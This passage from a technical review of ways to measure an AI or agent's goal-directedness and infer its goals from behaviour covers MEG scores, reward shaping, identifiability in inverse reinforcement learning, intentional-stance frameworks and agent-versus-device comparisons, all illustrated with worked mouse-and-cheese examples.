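The observer can make predictions when the new conditions were common in the old environment. If 90% of patients had been at that blood pressure, and the treatments had succeeded there for 80% and 30% of all patients, the ranges would be 80–90% and 30–40%, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Seeing the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, no amount of recorded behaviour lets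 the observer rule anything out.

### Which situations count

Even within one environment, the score depends on where the system spends its time. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if an early choice leads them to different places. Suppose a building has an east wing and a west wing, each with ten rooms in which the cheese is on the left or the right. Two mice would both always find the cheese in the east wing and flip a coin in each room of the west wing. They differ only at the entrance, where one turns east and the other west. The mouse that turns east scores 6.93 nats and the other scores zero.

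The definition works as intended here, because it averages over the situations that the system's own policy produces. To find out what either mouse can do, a measurer should start each one in both wings. The choice of starting points then becomes part of the measurement, and any sample of test situations can be misleading if the system acts differently when it recognises a test.

### Changing the environment on purpose

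*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water optimally, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example puts ice in the three-square grid, so that the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse can't see it. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it was going right because of the cheese. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually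 slides the wrong way. A mouse that wants the cheese should again reverse its choice.

Kenton and colleagues represent these features of the world, and the mouse's decision rule, as *mechanism variables*, which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another. Their algorithms use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions are chosen to increase.

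On the original ice, a mouse that always goes right out of habit gets the maximum MEG score of 0.69 for wanting cheese, the same as a mouse that would adapt. The experiment tells them apart, but it also classifies some systems in surprising ways. A thermostat does not count as an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Similarly, a trained policy is generally not an agent, although the training process is.

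MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, and the MEG paper criticises the earlier approach. That approach doesn't define which variables are mechanisms, and one can draw the same causal model with or without them. Its algorithm finds an agent in one drawing of the mouse example but not in the other. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer, assumes that the agent's utility is already among the variables, and is harder to apply in practice. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG's main drawback is that a score may not carry over to new conditions. They suggest computing it on behaviour under interventions, but leave this to future work.

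The mouse on ice shows how that could work. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the other half, and the mouse knows which kind of trial it is in. A mouse that adapts gets the cheese 70% of the time and still scores 0.69. The habitual mouse gets it 50% of the time, as a random mouse would, and scores zero. The cheese's usual location is now an ordinary variable that the mouse can observe, so nobody needs to decide whether it is a mechanism. But the measurer has to be able to change the environment and let the system find out about the change, and the result covers only the changes tried.

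### Two mice

So far, nothing in the mouse's environment has responded to what the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice, *a* and *b*, in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where the cheese is, but each can smell it and observe the other's decision, and they move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual method of multiplying probabilities along the arrows no longer works.

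The measurer also has to decide whether the mice are cooperating, so that both benefit when either finds the cheese, or racing for it. Letting them take turns doesn't remove the difficulty. If *b* sees *a* walk away from the cheese, *a* may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and *b*'s best move depends on which. Game theorists have methods for solving such problems, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

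That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to score one mouse at a time. The measurer can avoid solving the game by holding *b*'s policy fixed and treating *b* as part of the dynamics, like the ice. The objection is stronger when *b* learns, because the score compares *a* with policies that *a* did not follow, and *b* might have responded differently to those.

Treating the other mouse as part of the environment can also give a skilled mouse a low score. Suppose *a* hides on the left or the right with its cheese, *b* searches one side, and *a* keeps the cheese only if *b* searches the wrong side. Against a skilled opponent, each mouse does best to flip a coin. When *b* does so, every policy works equally well for *a*, so *a* scores zero for wanting to keep its cheese. If *b* becomes careless and searches the left 80% of the time, and *a* notices and always hides on the right, *a* scores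 0.69.

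## Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Even if a measurer has the right model of the environment, unlimited recordings, and a system that really is Boltzmann-rational, several utility functions can explain the behaviour equally well. As noted earlier, a change in β can offset rescaled utilities, and a negative β can offset reversed ones. Knowing β removes both ambiguities, but others remain.

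### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a way to change the rewards for individual steps without changing which policies are optimal. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and let the potential be zero once the run has ended. Then add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. This is called *potential-based reward shaping*. The mouse's tunnel, with its bonus for entering and larger penalty for leaving, was an example, with a potential of 1,000 on the tunnel. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any change other than shaping and positive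 rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

Shaping also leaves Boltzmann policies unchanged, as an example with three states shows. A mouse starts in its nest and goes to either the kitchen or the garden. In the kitchen it then takes a piece of cheese or leaves it, and in the garden it turns left or right. The run ends after this second move. Taking the cheese earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. Let γ = 0.5 and β = ln 7, so that a reward of 1 has weight 7 and a reward of 0 has weight 1.

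In the kitchen, the mouse takes the cheese with probability 7/8. The weights of its options add up to 8 in the kitchen and 2 in the garden. The mouse's first move is to choose between the two places. Because it discounts by one half, each place's weight in that choice is the square root of its total. The ratio of √8 to √2 is 2 to 1, so the mouse goes to the kitchen with probability 2/3.

Now give the kitchen a potential of 10 and the other two states a potential of 0.

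| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Probability under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest to kitchen | 0 | 5 | 2/3 |
| Nest to garden | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| In the kitchen, take the cheese | 1 | −9 | 7/8 |
| In the kitchen, leave the cheese | 0 | −10 | 1/8 |
| In the garden, turn either way | 0 | 0 | 1/2 each |

The kitchen's soft value falls by 10, from 1.07 to −8.93. Discounting reduces that loss to 5, which the new reward for entering the kitchen exactly offsets. Someone who saw only the shaped rewards would think the mouse loves entering the kitchen and hates the end of every visit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, shaping lowers the soft value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*). Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between those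 values, so they stay the same at every β.

### What noisy choices reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom is left when the measurer knows β, the dynamics and the discount factor. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces π with *v* as its soft value:

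$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(S') \mid s, a\right].$$

The policy does not determine *v*. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find, but the policy gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves *n* degrees of freedom. In the mouse example, there are six rewards and three independent probabilities, which leaves one free potential for each of the three states.

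If *v* is zero everywhere, each reward is proportional to the logarithm of the action's probability, which is the trivial fit again. This fit describes an agent that considers only the current step's reward, and Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly assume such an agent.

Mistakes help identify the goal because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another. If a mouse always takes the cheese, we learn only that it prefers taking it, but if it takes the cheese seven times in eight and β is known to be ln 7, we can infer that taking it is better by exactly 1. Skalse and colleagues find the same for people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. If someone prefers a single step to no step at all with probability *P*, and their errors follow the Boltzmann rule, the step's reward is (1/β) ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). Such comparisons determine the reward of every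 possible step and leave no ambiguity from shaping, while comparisons without errors reveal only an order. This advantage relies heavily on unlimited data and on errors that follow the Boltzmann rule exactly.

A Boltzmann policy leaves a further ambiguity when rewards depend on where an action leads, as they did for the mouse on the slippery floor. The measurer learns an action's average reward but not how that reward is divided among the possible results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this and shaping are the only two ambiguities, given β, the dynamics and the discount factor. Neither matters to someone who wants an optimal policy for the same environment, since all the reward functions that fit the Boltzmann policy equally well agree on which policies are optimal. But the ambiguity about how reward is divided matters a great deal in a new environment, because wherever the transition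 probabilities have changed, these reward functions can give an action any average reward.

Restricting the class of utility functions can rule out many of the goals that fit the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues analyse rewards that depend only on the present state. Suppose a mouse walks round a ring of six squares, alternately black and white, and must step left or right each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from that of every black one does not change its behaviour, because either step takes it to the other colour. If the mouse may also stand still, it chooses between a black square and a white one at every step, and its choices then determine all six rewards up to a constant.

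### Watching the agent elsewhere

A second environment can distinguish between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well in the first. If the kitchen mouse became more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would go to the kitchen 78% of the time under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, it would go there about once in 700 trials, because entering still earns 5 but the later loss of 10 now counts as 9.

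Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function and sufficiently different discount factors or dynamics determines that function up to a constant, which affects no choice in the unending tasks they study. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. The reward function cannot be identified if shaping the true rewards with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same false rewards in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to a third environment.

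Cao and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. Given a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their method found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true ones. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the method recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

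The two environments must differ substantially, or small errors in the estimated policies will become large errors in the rewards. If the kitchen mouse's discount factor rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, the original rewards would predict that it chooses the kitchen 67% of the time, and the shaped rewards would predict 63%. Telling these apart would take several hundred trials.

Changing the dynamics can distinguish shaped rewards from the original ones only if the rewards are for actions rather than their results. Suppose the kitchen door sticks, so a mouse heading for the kitchen ends up in the garden half the time. If the shaped reward of 5 is for setting off, the mouse sets off more than 99% of the time, compared with 59% under the original rewards. If the 5 is for getting in, the mouse sets off 59% of the time under both the shaped and original rewards. Shaping that rewards results leaves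 behaviour the same under any dynamics, so changing the dynamics cannot reveal it, but it also never leads to a wrong prediction while the discount factor stays the same.

An experimenter can learn more about an agent's rewards by choosing its environments than by taking them as they come. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls differences of scale and zero point *representational* unidentifiability and treats them as harmless. It calls the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because further experiments can remove it. For an optimal agent with rewards on *d* states, the paper's algorithm finds the rewards to within ε after a number of environments that grows only as log(*d*/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. In a simple maze, the algorithm did much better than methods confined to one environment.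 *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) then studies how to infer rewards that carry over to new tasks.

All of these methods assume that the agent keeps the same reward function from one environment to the next. This assumption is reasonable for a mouse whose door sticks, but less safe for an AI system retrained with a new discount factor, because the retraining could also change its goal.

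### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

So far we have assumed that the measurer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model this step as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The Boltzmann rule with a given β is one planner. A person's planner would include all their biases, mistakes and beliefs. Beliefs are themselves hard to infer from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can infer from an AI's behaviour alone whether it expects its decisions to be fair or harmful.

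Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent's policy is deterministic and that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy. The observer must split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that returns this policy whatever the reward function is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they show that for any policy a helper adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the policy fall short of the optimum by at least half the worst possible shortfall. Observing the agent in more environments may not help, because a planner can specify what the agent does in each of them.

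Three of the splits are both simple and useless.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It is perfectly irrational and hates everything it does |
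| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |

Behaviour alone is also not enough to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Someone who wants *R* and plans with a certain bias behaves identically to someone who wants the opposite of *R* but reverses every reward before planning with the same bias.

### Whether simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor favours these contrived splits rather than rejecting them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Given the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy, a few extra instructions can run that planner to obtain the policy, then repackage the policy as any of the three useless splits. The programs for those splits are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. The mirror image needs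 only a double negation.

They conjecture that the intended split is much longer, because it records which of a person's choices were mistakes and how bad each one was. Suppose the shortest split takes a million bits, repackaging it into a useless split adds 100, and the intended split takes 1,010,000. A prior that halves with every extra bit would favour the useless split over the intended one by a factor of 2 to the power 9,900.

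The argument depends mostly on the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples instead of a proof. Irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account has to include many such details. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational, and thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple procedure for separating goals from errors. This is good evidence that people do not share one precise idea of the intended split, but weaker evidence about how long a program that split requires. If a brain computes its actions from something like a reward and a planning process, the shortest program for the policy may compute them the same way, and the useless splits would then be slightly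 longer than the intended one.

Under a simplicity prior, a description only ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely, so simplicity might still favour an agent that pursues its goal over its mirror image. But the result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their theorems for "reasonable" languages, in which the repackaging is short, and concede that the intended split is the shortest of all in some languages.

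Another worry is that the argument proves too much. It would apply equally to physics, where one could rewrite the history of the universe as a single "law" with no starting conditions by adding a few bits to the description. But both versions of physics describe the same events, whereas a helper uses the goal it infers to decide how to act, and one who accepts the opposite of a person's goal will work against that person.

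Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable degree of rationality, and that observation cannot supply them. People evidently have some, since they constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree. One approach that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising is to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to a person's systematic errors.

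### A score without a goal

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a forum post that follows up the Occam's razor paper, distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour, from a "preference stance", which they take to find out what they should try to satisfy.

MacDermott and colleagues base their goal-directedness score on predictions, so any two utility functions with the same set of Boltzmann policies get the same score. The kitchen mouse, for example, scores 0.27 nats under both the original and the shaped rewards. The highest score over a utility class is also the same whether one utility function reaches it or many do. Behaviour can therefore determine how goal-directed a system is, relative to a utility class and a noise model, without determining its goal.

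The same fact limits the known-utility score. If someone suspected that the mouse liked kitchens and tested the shaped rewards, they would find 0.27 nats of apparent support, but this would not be evidence that the mouse likes kitchens rather than cheese.

The defence also assumes a particular planner. By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, a score that allowed every planner would give every deterministic system the maximum for every goal. For example, a mouse that always steps left would get the maximum score for wanting cheese, because one possible planner steps left whatever the goal. The Boltzmann rule prevents this, but it is a normative assumption in their sense, since the measurer supplies it rather than inferring it from the data. Replacing it with epsilon-greedy noise can double a system's score even if its behaviour stays the same.

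The Boltzmann measure gives different scores to the useless ways of splitting behaviour into a goal and a degree of rationality. An agent that wants nothing scores zero, because a Boltzmann agent with no preferences acts at random. An agent that wants to do whatever it does gets the maximum score, and only restricting the class of utility functions rules it out. An agent that hates everything it does also gets the maximum, through a negative β.

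Restricting the class can make a goal look better established than it is. If the measurer includes only rewards for taking the cheese, the search will find that the mouse wants cheese without ever testing the shaped alternative. That result comes from the choice of class rather than from the mouse's behaviour.

Near-ties are also more troublesome in practice than exact ties, because they can occur between unrelated goals. Suppose the cheese is on the warmer side of the three-square grid in 99% of trials, and a mouse steps towards the cheese 80% of the time regardless of the warmth. It scores 0.193 nats for wanting cheese and 0.185 for wanting warmth. The measurer would need about 365 trials before a typical record favoured cheese by 20 to 1. With fewer trials, chance can easily decide which goal scores higher, although the top score hardly changes. If the cheese were always on the cold side,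 a mouse that wanted cheese and one that wanted warmth would tend to step in opposite directions, and about four trials would give the same odds. But only a measurer who had already thought of warmth would know to run those trials.

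## Whether every system can be read as an agent

The Boltzmann rule assumes that agents make mistakes. An observer could instead assume perfect planning, and ask which goals and beliefs could be attributed to a system without contradiction so that its behaviour would be the best possible. McGregor and colleagues develop this version of Dennett's intentional stance and find that every system has at least one such reading.

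### An imagined environment with a success signal

In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer then imagines an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, this environment also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. They call the environment and its signal together a *teleo-environment*. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to produce success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting success.

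In a single trial in the three-square grid, the observer can read a mouse that always steps towards the cheese as an agent by imagining the real grid, with success when the mouse gets the cheese. For a mouse that always steps left, the observer can imagine a grid in which the cheese is always on the left. The real grid wouldn't work for this mouse, because another policy would get the cheese more often. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, whereas IRL usually assumes the environment is known and infers only the goal.

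Because only the first success counts, the beliefs that an observer can attribute to a system change as if the system had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose a mouse wants at least one piece of cheese in its nest but can't see whether it has any. Nine times in ten, a piece has already arrived, and a second piece is behind the left door. Otherwise the nest is empty, and the first piece is behind the right door. The mouse should go right, even though the cheese is probably on the left, because its choice matters only if the nest is empty. It therefore acts as if it knew the nest was empty.

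McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' theorem but also assumes that there has been no success so far. In an MDP that rewarded every piece of cheese, the mouse should go left because the second piece would count too.

### Which systems have a reading

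The proofs are in a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. In one of its imagined environments, called "doom", success never occurs, so every policy has a success probability of zero and every policy is optimal. Any system, including a rock or a coin-flipping mouse, can therefore be read as an agent in a hopeless situation. The nearest equivalent in the Boltzmann framework is a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, for which every system scores zero.

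A stricter test requires the policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy passes this test for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

Every deterministic policy passes, because there is an environment that tests for it. As long as the system has followed the policy so far, each step has a 3/4 chance of producing success. After the first departure from the policy, success becomes impossible. If the environment tests for stepping left, a mouse that always steps left is certain to succeed eventually. A mouse that flips a coin at every step succeeds with probability 6/7, because it may step right before the first success. The chance of success at each step has to be below 1. Otherwise the system would be certain to succeed at the first step and could do anything afterwards, so several policies would be equally good.

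No random policy passes the test. A mouse that steps left with probability 0.8 is a mixture of a mouse that steps left and one that steps right. Its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't do better than both. This means a random policy is optimal only when it ties with others.

The testing environment corresponds to the trivial fit in IRL, in which the system's goal is to do exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues suspect that attributing such a goal to a real system will rarely, if ever, be useful.

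### Random choices as errors or as ties

The two frameworks treat randomness differently. A mouse that gets the cheese 99% of the time scores 0.64 nats for wanting cheese, close to the maximum of 0.69, because the Boltzmann model treats its rare wrong steps as errors. Under the optimality framework, an observer can't attribute that goal to the mouse in the real grid, because a mouse that always got the cheese would do better.

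A mouse that steps toward the cheese 99% of the time has exactly the same readings as a mouse that flips a coin. Wherever the cheese is, both mice sometimes step left and sometimes step right, so each is optimal only in environments where the two steps are equally good. The framework therefore can't explain why the first mouse finds the cheese much more often. The Boltzmann model can, because it keeps the goal fixed and fits the amount of error.

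Limits on memory can make a random policy the best one available. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from decision theory, the absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second one but can't remember whether they have passed any. The driver must therefore continue with the same probability *p* at every exit, and so takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 1/2, which gives a success rate of 1/4, whereas always continuing or always turning off never succeeds.

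For this driver, flipping a coin is better than any other policy, and the exact odds matter. If the driver wanted the third exit, the best probability of continuing would be 2/3. The earlier argument about mixtures doesn't apply, because a driver who chose at random between "always continue" and "always turn off" would have to remember the choice.

However, the beliefs attributed to the driver don't update sensibly. After passing one exit, a driver who had kept track would be certain to turn off at the next, but the absent-minded driver flips the coin again. McGregor and colleagues prove that consistent updating is always possible when there are no limits on the policy, and give a condition under which it remains possible with such limits. The absent-minded driver doesn't meet that condition.

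Like any system that chooses by coin flip, this driver has a MEG score of zero for every goal. A system can therefore score low even when it does as well as its memory allows.

### Whether a score needs a dividing line

Orseau and colleagues define agents and devices, then use a system's behaviour to decide which it is. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. If every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, then being optimal for a goal doesn't distinguish agents from non-agents. Their more accessible paper is milder and describes the theorem as a challenge that such a method would have to overcome.

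Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by philosophical argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have 20° as its goal, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, which they call part of a *reference frame*. The frame must also specify where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They mention predictive usefulness as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but leave open which principles are defensible.

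A graded predictive score, such as the one MacDermott and colleagues propose, doesn't require a line between agents and non-agents. The mouse that always steps left would be uniquely optimal in some imagined environment, but it still scores zero for pursuing the cheese in the real grid.

This reply holds only if the measurer has fixed the environment model and ruled out the trivial fit. The theorem is therefore a good reason to choose the utility class before looking at the behaviour.

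The objection that every system can be read as an agent is less of a problem for prediction. The testing environment contains the whole policy, so an observer has to know everything the system will do before constructing it. An observer who has seen only ten steps can construct many such environments, which imply different eleventh steps. If the observer instead attributes a desire for cheese to the system, they can predict the eleventh step from where the cheese is.

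McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which readings are consistent but can't rank them. It therefore leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and other resources may provide a way to rank readings, but they have only begun to study these limits.

### Reading the system's internal states

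*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) assumes that the observer knows how the system works inside as well as how it behaves. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it from signals. The observer assigns each of the system's internal states a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of some POMDP.

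The beliefs assigned to a system's internal states must meet two conditions. When the system receives a signal, its next internal state must stand for the belief that Bayes' theorem gives after that signal. The system's output must also be the optimal action for its current belief. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a system together with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for which both conditions hold.

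One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0.5, one signal changes it to 0.648 and the other to 0.12. If the number stands for the probability of being in the first state of a two-state problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978, these are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. The machine's rule for choosing actions is also the optimal one that Sondik found. An observer can therefore interpret the machine as tracking a hidden state and acting on what it has inferred.

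Examining a system's internal state can rule out beliefs that its behaviour alone would allow. If a mouse is in the same internal state whether yesterday's cheese was on the left or the right, we can't say it remembers which side the cheese was on. But examining the internal state doesn't rule out trivial readings. For any deterministic machine, an observer can imagine a hidden world that copies the machine's internal state, and a reward for whatever action the machine takes in that state. Both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions then hold.

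The conditions are also strict. A system fails them if it updates its beliefs only approximately, or if it usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these assumptions for precision, not because they are realistic for living things. A Boltzmann score is less strict, since an occasional mistake only lowers it.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a system can qualify as having beliefs. The theorem covers any system that, given a suitable starting point, can keep itself or its surroundings within some acceptable range indefinitely, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting so that its goal stays satisfied. These beliefs are sets of possibilities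 without probabilities.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so only one belief, which never changes. It also applies to a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. Virgo and colleagues conclude that reading the doorstop as an agent is trivial, unlike reading the detective as one, and that many systems fall somewhere in between. They suggest that numerical measures might show which readings are better, but don't propose any specific measure.

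MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a system's mechanism could reveal which variables it cares about, and that the findings could still hold when its circumstances change. They hope to score neural networks using utility functions that take the networks' hidden states as input. However, they regard reverse-engineering networks as a young field and behavioural measures as more practical for now.

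Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, compute a number from a model of an agent's beliefs. Active inference is a theory from neurobiology in which an agent chooses actions both to get the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. In their maze, one side has cheese and the other has an electric shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is, and going left or right traps it there. They measure *empowerment*, the most information that the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, because left and right each have an equal chance of leading to cheese or a shock and so count as one option. It rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, after the agent visits the cue, and falls to 0 in the trap. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand, and the calculation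 does not use its preference for cheese. An agent that preferred the shock would get the same numbers, and one that had just reached the cheese would get 0, which they classify as low agency. Empowerment therefore measures how much control is available to an agent, while MEG measures how well a goal explains what the agent does.

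## Comparing a goal with a mechanical description

MEG compares a goal only with uniform guessing, so it can attribute regular behaviour to a goal when a simple rule, such as turning at every wall, would explain it better. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with such a rule instead. They call a system a *device* when an observer describes it by its input-output rule, and an *agent* when the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which description makes the recorded behaviour more probable.

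### Agents against devices

The observer first lists the input-output rules a device could follow, gives each a prior weight, and takes the weighted average of the probabilities they assign to the recorded actions. This average, *M*_d, is the probability of those actions if the system is a device.

The observer then does the same for agents. For each candidate goal, they work out the probability of the record under an epsilon-greedy policy, averaged over epsilon, and then average over the goals, which gives *M*_g. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

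$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

In ten trials in the three-square grid, the cheese is on each side five times. An observer who treats the mouse as a device has to learn separately, from the record, how it responds to cheese on the left and to cheese on the right. If the mouse always responds the same way on a given side, the observer predicts its five responses there with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. The two sides together give 1/36, a loss of 3.58 nats. An observer who supposes that the mouse wants cheese only has to learn how reliably it gets the cheese. For a mouse that never misses, the ten probabilities run from 1/2 to 10/11 and multiply to 1/11, a loss of 2.40 nats.

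| Record of ten trials | Uniform guessing | Device | Agent that wants cheese | Agent that wants to be on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 6.93 | 3.58 | 2.40 | 7.93 |
| Always left | 6.93 | 3.58 | 7.93 | 2.40 |

If cheese is the only candidate goal, the first mouse is an agent with probability 77% and the second with probability 1.3%. The agent description fits the first mouse only slightly better than the device description because two responses are almost as easy to learn as one goal. If the ten trials had put the mouse in ten different situations, each needing its own response, the device's loss would have been 6.93 nats, while the agent's would still have been 2.40.

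The second mouse shows how much the result depends on the two lists. If the only candidate goal is to be on the left, the probability that this mouse is an agent is 77%. The device list includes the rule "always step left", but that rule has no more weight than any other pair of responses.

### Six trajectories in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a walled grid with four coloured balloons. There were four candidate goals, one for reaching each balloon. The mechanical description treated the triangle as a device whose next move could depend only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The researchers chose the triangle's moves themselves and computed the loss, in nats, under each description.

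| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description, and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 19.47 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 6.85 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 11.49 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 25.46 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 34.18 |
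| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 2.47 |

The posterior depends only on the difference between the two losses. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85 nats, so the record is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent description. The probability that it is an agent is 940/941, or 99.9%. (For the wall-follower, the paper prints a posterior that implies a lead of about 17.24 nats, but the two losses printed with it give 25.46. The device wins either way.)

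The slow route to the balloon gets a larger lead than the direct one, despite its many mistakes. Its record is longer, and Orseau and colleagues say that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours. MEG's total is also higher when the goal is more difficult and when there are more decisions.

For the random triangle, the posterior is 92% in favour of a device. Yet uniform guessing would have a loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.63 nats, which is better than either description. The device's posterior is high because the probabilities of the two descriptions must sum to 100%, even when both fit poorly. Adding uniform guessing as a third hypothesis with equal prior weight would give it 95%, the device 5% and the agent less than half a per cent. A comparison with chance is therefore still useful when the agent is also compared with a mechanical description.

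For the triangle that changes its goal, an agent description with a single fixed goal had a loss of 92.14 nats, 27.66 more than the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a *switching prior*, which allows the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This reduced the agent description's loss to 30.30 nats. For a system that never switches, the prior adds at most ln(*t* + 1) nats to the loss, or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. A MEG score for any single balloon would have the same problem as the fixed-goal description, because its utility function does not change during the run.

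### The wall-follower against chance

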